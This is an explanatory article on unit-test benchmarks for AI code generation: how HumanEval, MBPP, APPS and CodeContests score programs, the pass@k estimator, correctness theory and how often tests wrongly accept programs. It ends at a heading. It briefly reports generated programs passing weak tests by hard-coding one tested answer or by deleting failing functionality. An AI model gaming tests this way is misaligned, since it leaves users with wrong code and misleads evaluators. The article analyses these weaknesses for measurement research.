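# Unit-test benchmarks for AI coding and what they show about correctness

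## The benchmarks and how they score a program

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model receives a description of a task and returns a program. A computer then runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The headline score is the share of tasks for which the program gives the right output for every input. HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and CodeContests set this pattern in 2021 and 2022. HumanEval and MBPP still appear in technical reports on new models in the second half of 2026.

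A program's specification is the text that states what it must do. In these benchmarks, the specification is in ordinary English, often with an example or two. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. For example, a test might call an addition function on 2 and 3 and check that it returns 5. All the tests for a task make up its test suite, and a program that fails one of them normally fails the task. The expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, a program supplied with the task that the benchmark's builders take to be correct.

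### Why researchers run the code

Until 2021 most researchers scored generated code roughly as they scored machine translation, by comparing its text with a reference answer. They usually used BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that text comparison cannot account for the vast number of programs that correctly solve a task. Renaming the variables or choosing another algorithm greatly reduces the overlap without changing the program's behaviour. A program that matches the reference except for one wrong character can also score well and still fail.

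When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for correct and incorrect programs on the same tasks, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that BLEU could even rise as correctness fell. For GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, BLEU rose from 27.1 on the easiest problems to 29.3 on the hardest, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to zero.

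Chen and colleagues also argued for using tests on the grounds that programmers already judge code by them. Few organisations write every test before the program, but most require new code to pass some tests before merging it. Testing generated code means running programs whose behaviour is unknown, so OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could not reach the network or alter the host machine.

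### One task from prompt to verdict

Task 31 in OpenAI's published copy of HumanEval shows the whole procedure. The prompt is the first line of a Python function, `def is_prime(n):`, followed by a docstring, a comment that describes what the function does. The docstring reads "Return true if a given number is prime, and false otherwise" and adds seven examples: 1, 4 and 6 should give False, and 11, 61, 101 and 13441 should give True. The model has to write the body of the function.

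The test suite has 13 checks. Seven repeat the examples from the docstring. The other six use 5, 11 (a second time), 17, 5 × 17, 11 × 7 and 13441 × 19, so only five checks use numbers that aren't in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues published eight attempts at this task by Codex, their 12-billion-parameter model. Three passed, and five failed. One of the failures contains only a comment saying it will implement the function. The other four look for divisors from 2 upwards and return True if they find none. This gives the right answer for every number in the suite except 1, which has no divisors to try and is therefore reported as prime. The benchmark scores all four programs as wrong because they fail the check on 1, although they pass every other check.

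One of the three passing programs is incorrect. It treats 1 as a special case but returns True for 0, which is not a prime, and no test in the suite uses 0.

### Four benchmarks

HumanEval has 164 tasks of this kind, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues compared some of the tasks to easy software interview questions. OpenAI staff wrote the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of source code, where solutions to existing exercises are easy to find. For example, they counted more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

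A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which was built at Google. Crowdworkers who knew basic Python wrote 974 short tasks, each with a description of about a sentence, a reference solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP puts all three tests in the prompt, partly to clarify vague descriptions. *PaT* (2026), a paper on generating code with retries, warns that this leaks the answers to any method that uses tests to select or repair its programs.

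APPS is larger and harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from sites where programmers practise and compete, with 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions written by people. The average problem statement runs to 293 words. Half the problems are for training and half for testing, and the test half averages 21.2 tests per problem. The problems fall into three bands:

- introductory (3,639 problems), such as counting the vowels in a string, which a programmer with a year or two of experience can do without complicated algorithms;
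- interview (5,000), which call for things like trees and graphs;
- competition (1,361), at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

APPS also has two scores. The test case average is the mean share of tests that a program passes. Strict accuracy counts a problem only if the program passes all of its tests, so a program that passes 20 of 21 adds 0.95 to the total behind the test case average but nothing to strict accuracy. GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the test case average because strict accuracy was then so close to zero that it might hide progress. They expected later work to drop the test case average, and Chen and colleagues did so within two months.

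*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeContests alongside AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest programming. CodeContests has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. Contest problems present the task through a story and limit time and memory, so a correct but slow program should fail. Each test problem has on average 1.7 example tests, which appear in the problem statement, and 9.4 hidden tests taken from Codeforces. The DeepMind team added about 193 generated tests per problem because they had found that existing test suites accepted many wrong programs. They altered existing inputs at random, ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, so the solutions' agreement is the oracle (what decides the right output) for these tests.

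The team also split the problems by date. All training data was public by 14 July 2021, and the test problems appeared after 21 September 2021, so the training data could not have included them.

### Computing pass@k

Language models usually generate text by sampling each piece at random from a set of likely ones, so a model given the same prompt twice may solve the task once and fail it the other time. Pass@k accounts for this by measuring the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test, averaged over all tasks.

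Take one task, and let p be the chance that a single sample passes. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p, and the question is how to estimate this quantity from a limited number of samples. The obvious method is to draw k samples and see whether any passes. It is right on average but very noisy, because each task contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples per task (200, for k up to 100), counted the c samples that passed, and asked how a random handful of k out of those n would have fared. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n,k) possible handfuls, and C(n−c,k) of them contain only failures. Hence

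pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

If fewer than k samples failed, no handful can consist of failures alone, and the estimate is 1.

Suppose n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of samples that passed. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five samples, of which 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The same model scores 0.30 or 0.92 on the same task depending on k, so a pass rate means very little without its k. With 200 samples the binomial coefficients become inconveniently large, so OpenAI's script instead multiplies the factors 1 − k/i for every i from n−c+1 to n. For k = 5 this gives 3/8 × 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/12, which equals 21/252.

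The formula is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. The k samples in any handful are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over all handfuls, and because each handful has the same expected result, the average does too. Chen and colleagues give a longer proof that sums over the binomial distribution of c.

Using the observed rate c/n in place of p underestimates pass@k on average. With 3 passes in 10 and k = 5, it gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83, while the unbiased formula gives 0.92. This shortcut amounts to drawing the k samples with replacement, so it can pick the same failure twice. If p is one half and n = k = 2, for example, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The probabilities of zero, one and two passes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, a weighted average of 0.625, while the unbiased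 formula gives 0, 1 and 1, a weighted average of 0.75. In the tests that Chen and colleagues ran, some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory using the shortcut could raise its score by drawing more samples from an unchanged model.

Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, also affects the score, and the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to include at least one success. The pass@1 and pass@100 scores in the same table may therefore have been measured at different temperatures.

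### Limiting the submissions

Pass@100 is the success rate of someone who can generate a hundred programs and use the hidden tests to pick the best one. A user asking for a new program does not have those tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, produced at least one passing program in 100 samples for 77.5% of HumanEval tasks. When Chen and colleagues instead picked one program per task by the model's average confidence in its text, the chosen program passed for 44.5% of tasks.

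Contestants lose points for wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues scored AlphaCode by n@k, the share of problems solved when the system may generate k programs but submit only n of them to the hidden tests. (Here n is the number of submissions, not the number of samples drawn as in the pass@k formula.) The system may choose its submissions by any method that uses only what a human contestant would see. Pass@k is the same as k@k, where the system submits every program, so it is an upper limit on n@k for the same k.

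"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" reports n@k, the share of problems solved by submitting n of k generated programs per problem. It mostly sets n to 10 and uses values of k up to a million. AlphaCode ran its programs on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on more made-up inputs and submitted one from each of the largest groups. This method solved 34.2% of the validation problems at 10@1,000,000 and 29.6% of the test problems at 10@100,000.

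When submissions are limited, the share of problems a model with a high pass@k can still solve depends on how well the visible examples separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They did this rather well in Chen and colleagues' tests of Codex on introductory APPS problems. One sample solved 4.1% of the problems, and a thousand samples, all submitted, solved 25.0%. One program chosen from those that passed the three examples in the problem statement solved 22.8%.

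### What the authors said their scores measured

Chen and colleagues presented HumanEval as a measure of "functional correctness", counting a sample as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. They wrote that a strong student finishing an introductory course should solve more of the tasks than Codex did. They also built artificial tasks by chaining simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase". Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, although a person who can chain two such steps can chain ten.

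The paper cites a finding from earlier work on automatic program repair that most of one system's proposed repairs had passed weak test suites by deleting the functionality that failed. Developers write a few well-aimed tests with human mistakes in mind, and such tests may miss the faults in code that an algorithm generates. An appendix adds that evaluating generated code is pointless without a specification to compare it with, and that English specifications are ambiguous.

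Hendrycks and colleagues called the APPS tests a "gold-standard metric" and wrote that a model which did well on APPS would show that it could use data structures flexibly, follow instructions and understand human intent. Their main caveat concerns problems with only two or three tests, some of which accept just YES or NO as an answer, so a model can pass by guessing. They checked GPT-Neo's passing programs on these problems by hand. Of the 12 that had passed two tests, 8 were wrong, and of the 6 that had passed three, 1 was wrong. They divided the 8 by all 886 wrong programs on two-test problems and reported a false positive rate below 1%. That rate measures how often a wrong program passes, but a reader of the score wants to know how many passing programs are correct, and on the two-test problems only a third were.

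MBPP was published with the most thorough self-criticism of the three. One of its tasks asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Its three tests use 383, 254 and 200, of which only 383 is a Woodall number, and Google's model passed with a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Austin and colleagues judged such cases rare, since the model solved only three fewer problems when it was shown one test instead of three. But after writing harder tests for 50 tasks, they estimated that the solutions to about 12% of the problems they had counted as solved would fail such tests. Vague wording, on the other hand, lowered the score. After the team cleaned up the text and tests of 100 tasks, the share of them that the largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%. The same models mostly could not predict a given program's output for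 a given input, which the team took as a sign of a large gap between writing code that passes and understanding it.

### The scores from 2021 to 2026

Scores on HumanEval rose quickly. The 2025 figures below come from *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which gave each model one attempt per task and counted the failures.

| Model | Year of release | HumanEval pass@1 | Measured by |
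|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 11.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex | 2021 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 84.8% | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2025 | 95.7% | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 98.8% | Sharifloo and colleagues |

In 2021, the largest Google model solved 59.6% of the MBPP test tasks, counting a task as solved if any of 80 samples passed. More recently, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 11 tasks on a 378-task subset of MBPP, where the best models failed 9, and it failed 2 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. Benchmarks with so few failures are saturated and leave little room to tell strong models apart. All six models that Sharifloo and colleagues tried solved the same 113 HumanEval tasks, so any difference in their scores comes from the other 51. On LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding recent contest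 problems, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed 54 of 175.

Scores on APPS started lower, with GPT-3 solving 3 of the 5,000 test problems in 2021. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists results for CodeChain, a 2023 method in which a model revises its own programs. With GPT-4, CodeChain reached 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems.

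Despite saturation, HumanEval and MBPP are still used in 2026, mainly for small models and for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 41.5% on HumanEval and 62.4% on MBPP for its base model. Many reports use HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which keep the tasks and add far more tests; *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+. In *Think Twice* (2026), base models' HumanEval+ scores range from 7.9% for OLMoE 1B-7B to 48.8% for Qwen3 8B and higher, a spread wide enough to compare models. Researchers also use HumanEval+ to study other questions. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) ran five older OpenAI models on it to see how demands for a certain output format, an assigned persona and urgent wording combine to change pass@1.

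Not all of these newer scores follow the 2021 procedure. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) takes one program per task at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. *No Second Run* (2026) averages over four samples, which is pass@1 with n = 4. For one rival model, it tries several prompts and keeps the best result on each benchmark. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports a pass@32 of 32.3% on HumanEval+ from 32 samples per task. When n equals k, the formula reduces to checking whether any sample passed, which is the noisy method Chen and colleagues set out to replace.

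APPS has shifted from a test for models to a source of training data. Sharifloo and colleagues left it out of their comparison because so many developers train on it that a good score might reflect contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. The code benchmarks in *Mellum2 Technical Report* and in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* include HumanEval and MBPP, but neither APPS nor CodeContests.

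## What correctness means and what passing tests shows

A benchmark score counts the programs that pass their tests, but users want programs that are correct. Correctness is relative to a specification. A formal specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. A program is correct if, for every input that meets the precondition, it halts and its output meets the postcondition.

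The same program can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another. One of Codex's passing programs for the prime-number task returns True for 0. The program is correct if the precondition allows only positive whole numbers, but wrong if it also allows 0. The docstring refers only to "a given number" and doesn't specify whether 0 is allowed. Many HumanEval docstrings have such gaps. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* adds explicit preconditions, such as n > 0, to 83 of the 164 tasks.

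### Partial and total correctness

The usual notation for such claims goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which uses P{Q}R to mean "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes". His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. Hoare proved that x = r + y × q and r < y when the program finishes, assuming only that the numbers are non-negative integers.

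The proof also covers y = 0, although division by zero is undefined. When y = 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever, so it never ends in a state where the postcondition is false. Hoare pointed out that his notation needs the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". This weaker property is called partial correctness, and a program that always loops forever has it for every specification. Total correctness also requires the program to halt, so Hoare's division program is totally correct only under the precondition y > 0. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) gave a method for proving partial correctness and termination together.

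Tests cannot establish that a program runs forever. A benchmark can only stop the program after a fixed time and count a failure, so an endless loop and a correct but slow program both fail.

### The specification and the user's wishes

Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes what its user intends, and that a proof can establish this only if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, argues in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that one never proves a program correct, only that it conforms to a specification. Conforming code can still have bugs if the specification is wrong, is incomplete, or relies on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

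A function that tests for primes by trying every possible divisor meets the HumanEval docstring, which does not mention speed. A user who gives it a 300-digit prime wants a faster function, because this one would not finish in their lifetime.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) defines a program's specification as its true requirements, which any written document may get wrong. This definition is convenient for theory because it leaves no gap between the specification and the requirements. But a benchmark can only check a program against what the benchmark's builders wrote down, so a program that is correct by that standard may still not do what the person who asked for it wanted.

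### What a passed suite entails

A correct program gives an acceptable output on every allowed test input, but a program that passes a test suite may still be incorrect. Staats and colleagues point out two separate reasons for this. The program may fail on inputs that the suite doesn't test, and the test oracle may be wrong about the right output for inputs that the suite does test.

Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound if it passes a run only when the program behaved correctly, and complete if it passes every run in which the program behaved correctly. An oracle that accepts every run is complete but useless. One that requires exactly 1⅓ when 1.3334 would do is incomplete and rejects good programs. Staats and colleagues consider sound oracles rare in practice, since most observe only part of what a program does. For example, a check on a function's return value cannot detect that the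 function also emptied the list it received. Passing tests therefore guarantees that a program is correct on the tested inputs only if the oracle is sound, although many people assume it always does.

The oracle problem is how to tell a program's right outputs from its wrong ones. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and remark that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to judge the output. Howden recalls that Weyuker suggested in 1982 writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the outputs of the two. The reference solution in a coding benchmark is such a second program, and it can have bugs too.

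HumanEval's task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. Part of the reference solution rejects a date if this condition holds:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python applies "and" before "or", so the reference solution's condition rejects any day above 30 in any month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. HumanEval's tests do not expose the mistake. If someone added that date to the tests and took the expected output from the reference solution, every correct program would fail the task, and a program with the same mistake could pass.

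What a passed suite entails is thus rather modest: on the tested inputs, in that run, the program's observed output agreed with the oracle.

### A function that loses its own sorting

Task 58 in HumanEval shows how a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, even when the oracle is right. The function receives two lists and must return the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so this can undo the sorting.

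Three of HumanEval's inputs for this task are:

- [4,3,2,8] and [], which share nothing;
- [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], which share 2 and 3;
- [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4], which share 2, 3 and 4.

The function passes on all of them. When both lists are [6,8,1], however, it returns [8,1,6] instead of [1,6,8].

The reason is how the standard Python interpreter stores a set. A small set occupies a table with eight slots, and a whole number n goes into slot n mod 8 if that slot is free. The interpreter lists the set by reading the slots in order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out sorted, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. Each of the three HumanEval inputs has an 8 in the first list but not the second, so 8 never appears in the output.

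More tests of the same kind would not have helped. There are 585 lists of up to three whole numbers from 0 to 7, which make 342,225 pairs, and the function gives the right answer on every pair. Measuring how much of the code the tests run, a common way of judging a suite, would not have helped either, because the function has no branches and a single test runs all of it.

### The chance that a wrong program passes

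If the test inputs were a random sample, statistics would give a more exact reading of a passed suite. Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a fraction t of all inputs, weighted by how often each input comes up, and suppose the tester draws n inputs independently with the same weights. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − t, so the program passes all n tests with probability

(1 − t)^n.

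HumanEval has about eight tests per task by Chen and colleagues' count. HumanEval+, the extended version, has 764 on average. The formula gives these chances of passing:

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Passes 8 tests | Passes 764 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 | about 10^−17 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.47 |

A program that is wrong on one input in twenty would pass all of eight tests about two times in three. It would have practically no chance of passing all of 764 tests, but a program that is wrong on one input in a thousand would still do so almost half the time.

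The formula also gives an upper bound on t after a clean run. Setting the chance of a clean run to 5% gives (1 − t)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − t) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small t, ln(1 − t) is close to −t, so t is about 3/n. If n independent tests reveal no failure, then, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 764 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.4%. After eight, it is 37.5% by the rule and 31% by the exact formula, because the rule is a poor approximation for so few tests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. No number of tests lowers it to zero, and a correct program is one for which t is exactly zero.

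The probability that the program is correct differs from the 95% because it also depends on what share of the model's programs are correct. Suppose half are correct and the other half are each wrong on 5% of inputs. Of every 100 programs, all 50 correct ones and about 33 of the wrong ones would pass eight random tests, so passing raises the probability that a program is correct from 0.50 to 0.60.

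### Why hand-picked tests do not fit the formula

The calculation is valid only if the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs that matters to the user. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, call random testing representative when its inputs follow the distribution the software will receive in operation. People who write benchmark tests by hand choose their inputs deliberately, often to resemble the examples in the task or to catch a particular mistake.

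This can make a suite much better than the formula suggests. Four of Codex's failed attempts at the prime-number task gave a wrong answer for 1 and passed every other check. If the inputs were random whole numbers from 1 to a million, a program whose only fault is at 1 would fail on one input in a million, and eight random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Picking tests by hand can also make a suite much worse. The set-ordering function often fails on lists of larger numbers, but any number of hand-picked lists of small numbers can miss the fault. The 764 tests in HumanEval+ are not independent draws either. For each task, software generated most of them by making small changes to about 30 starting inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, so many of them probably exercise the same behaviour. The table's figures for 764 tests describe an idealised random suite,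 so the real suite may catch more faults or fewer.

A benchmark's builders also don't know which distribution of inputs to sample from, because they don't know where the function will be used. The program that calls 0 a prime would almost never fail on random numbers up to a million, but it would fail often inside a larger program that frequently passes it 0.

### Dijkstra's argument

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He started from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It accepted 2^54 different pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users required every one to be correct because they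 did not know in advance which ones they would need.

A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample of cases, which may leave out whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that to show convincingly that a circuit or a program is correct, one has to use its internal structure. It follows, he wrote, that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

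Hardware is now fast enough to test every case in the example, but the argument still holds for larger inputs. At a billion multiplications a second, the 2^54 cases would take about seven months. Two 64-bit integers have 2^128 combinations, which would take about 10^22 years at the same speed.

Dijkstra also had a practical reason to want near-certainty about small pieces of code. If a program has N components, each independently correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. For a hundred functions that are each 99% likely to be correct, this is about 0.37. HumanEval and MBPP test programs about the size of one such function, and people usually want these functions as parts of larger programs.

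In *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, Bougé (1985) defends the dictum's distinction between failures and passes: one failed test shows that a program is incorrect, but a passed test does not show that it is correct. In a benchmark, a failed test shows that a program is incorrect only if the oracle never rejects a correct output. If a correct date checker failed on 31 December because of the faulty reference solution, the failure would reveal a bug only in the reference solution.

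### When a finite set of tests is enough

Taken literally, "never" is too strong. Dijkstra's own example implies this, since he rejected trying all the inputs only because it would take too long. If a function has a finite number of allowed inputs and always gives the same output for the same input, a tester with a correct oracle can try every input and find out whether the function is correct. Wayne adds that the inputs people care about may be finite even when the allowed ones are not. His example is a function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That is about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can test quickly.

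The limits on an exhaustive test's inputs have to come from how the program will be used, not from what is convenient for the tester. Testing the set-ordering function on all 342,225 pairs of short lists of numbers up to 7 proves it correct for those inputs, but the function gives wrong answers once the lists can include an 8.

Finitely many tests can also settle correctness on infinitely many inputs if the tester knows enough about the form of the program. Suppose the specification asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2, and somebody has established by reading the program that it computes a polynomial in n of degree at most 2, using exact arithmetic. If the program passes three tests, say at n = 0, 1 and 2, it is correct for every n. This is because the difference between the program's polynomial and the right one has degree at most 2 and is zero at three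 points, while a polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere. In general, d + 1 distinct inputs are enough when both polynomials have degree at most d.

Without the fact about degree, the three tests would not prove the formula correct. For example, n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) gives the right answer at 0, 1 and 2, but gives 12 instead of 6 at n = 3. The guarantee comes from combining the tests with a fact about the program's structure, as Dijkstra recommended.

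### Reliable and valid criteria

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for the general condition under which a passed test set proves correctness. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) they considered test criteria, rules that state which sets of tests are thorough enough. "Run every statement at least once" is one such rule. They defined two properties, which apply to a criterion together with a particular program and specification:

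- The criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either all of them pass or all of them fail.
- The criterion is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passes such a set but is wrong on some input. By validity, the program fails another set that satisfies the criterion. By reliability, it must then fail every such set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

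The set-ordering function shows why a criterion must be both reliable and valid. The criterion "at least three pairs of lists, with all numbers between 0 and 7" is reliable because every test set that satisfies it passes, but it is not valid because none of those test sets reveals the fault. The criterion "at least one pair of lists of any kind" is valid because a test set that compares [6,8,1] with itself satisfies it and fails, but it is not reliable because other test sets that satisfy it pass.

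Zhu and colleagues report Weyuker and Ostrand's 1980 result that, for any given program, every criterion is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion is not valid, every test set that satisfies it passes, so it is reliable. A criterion always has both properties for a correct program, because every test set passes. For an incorrect program, it has both only if every test set that satisfies it fails. To rely on a pass, a tester must therefore know beforehand that the program, if incorrect, would fail every test set that satisfies the criterion. Howden had shown by 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties in general.

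*Toward a theory of test data selection* also gives examples of tests that run every statement, every condition or every path of a program and still miss errors. According to Bougé, testing in this framework is a special case of proof, because running the tests completes the proof only after someone has proved that the criterion is reliable and valid.

A later proposal by Weyuker and Ostrand makes the missing knowledge more concrete. The tester divides the inputs into groups so that the program is either right on every input in a group or wrong on every one. One test per group is then enough. If a program that checks for primes can only be wrong about the number 1, the groups are {1} and everything else. But the division depends on the program as well as the specification. Another program might handle 1 correctly but mistake 49 for a prime, and a test on 11, which is in the same group as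 49, would miss the error.

### Whether any benchmark meets these conditions

HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and CodeContests all fix a task's test suite before the model writes its program. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, the criterion is "use exactly this suite". It is trivially reliable because only one test set satisfies it. It is valid for every possible program only if no incorrect program can pass. That is impossible when the allowed inputs outnumber the tests, because a program can store the expected outputs for the tested inputs and return nonsense for all others. The Woodall-number function that passed MBPP's tests by accepting only 383 was close to such a program.

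Passing a test suite could show that a program is correct on every input if the task had few possible inputs and the suite covered them all. Most tasks in these benchmarks, however, take arbitrary numbers, strings or lists. Contest problems usually limit their inputs to a finite set, but even ten integers between 1 and a billion allow 10^90 combinations.

For some tasks, passing tests could also prove a program correct if we knew the program's form. HumanEval has a task to add two numbers, which the benchmark checks on more than 100 random inputs. If we knew that a submitted program computes ax + by + c for some constants, three tests would show whether it is correct: (0,0) determines c, (1,0) then determines a, and (0,1) determines b. Knowing the form requires reading the program, and the benchmarks only run it.

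Bernot (1991) argues that a test set means something only together with an oracle and a set of hypotheses about the program. The hypotheses are what must be true of the program for passing the tests to imply that it is correct. Testing a finite function on every input requires only the hypothesis that the function behaves the same way each time. In the polynomial example, the hypothesis is the bound on the degree. Anyone who treats a HumanEval pass as a sign of correctness relies on a much looser hypothesis, that a model's incorrect programs usually fail on at least one of the few inputs the test author thought of. Logic can't establish this, and it may hold for one task or model but not another. We can check it by taking a closer look at programs that passed.

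## How often the tests give the wrong verdict

A test suite can wrongly accept a program that passes every test but violates the specification (a false positive), or wrongly reject one that meets the specification but fails at least one test (a false negative). To count false positives, researchers have read passing programs by hand, run them on more inputs, or sent them to a stricter judge. In their samples, between zero and 67% of passing programs were wrong. The quality of the tests explains part of this range, but much of it depends on which model wrote the programs and how many attempts it had.

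### Two rates with one name

Researchers use the term "false positive rate" for two different quantities:

- the acceptance rate, a, which is the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts;
- the error share, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses the term for the acceptance rate, while Li and colleagues used it for the error share when they checked the tests for AlphaCode. The two can differ widely. For GPT-Neo's programs on the APPS problems with two tests, the acceptance rate was 0.9% and the error share was 67%.

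A score also depends on the rejection rate, b, which is the share of correct programs that the suite rejects. Let p be the true success rate, meaning the share of a model's programs that are correct, and let s be the observed score, the share that pass. (In the pass@k formula, p stood for the chance of passing, which is s here.) Correct programs add p(1 − b) to the score and wrong programs add (1 − p)a, so

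s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The error share is the second term divided by the whole, (1 − p)a / s. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (s − a) / (1 − a − b).

This only works if a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the suite passes correct and wrong programs equally often, and the score contains no information about p.

The table shows what happens when the acceptance rate is 0.05.

| True success rate p | Score if b = 0 | Error share if b = 0 | Score if b = 0.05 |
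|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 49% | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 17% | 0.230 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 4.8% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.6% | 0.860 |

If a suite accepts 5% of wrong programs and never rejects a correct one, the share of passing programs that are wrong depends on p. Out of 1,000 programs at p = 0.05, the suite accepts all 50 correct programs and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so the error share is 49%. At p = 0.90, it accepts all 900 correct programs and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so the error share is 0.6%. An error share measured on a weak model in 2022 therefore doesn't carry over to a strong model.

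For strong models it is easier to think about failures. When b is zero, the formula becomes

1 − p = (1 − s) / (1 − a),

so the true failure rate is the observed failure rate divided by 1 − a. A model that fails the tests on 5% of tasks has a true failure rate of 5.3% if a is 0.05, but 10% if a is 0.5.

### How repeated attempts add wrong passes

Pass@k makes the problem worse because it counts a task as solved if even one of k programs is wrongly accepted. Suppose a model never solves a task, but the test suite accepts 1% of its wrong programs. Its pass@1 is 0.01, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

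This assumes the acceptance rate is the same on every task. If the suite accepted every program on one task in a hundred and no wrong program on the others, the average acceptance rate would still be 1%, but pass@100 would be only 0.01. Real suites fall in between, since some tasks have much weaker tests than others. With an average acceptance rate of 1%, pass@100 for such a model can't exceed 0.63, because 1 − (1 − a)^100 flattens as the acceptance rate a grows, so uneven rates always give a lower pass@100 than even ones with the same average.

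### AlphaCode's manual audit

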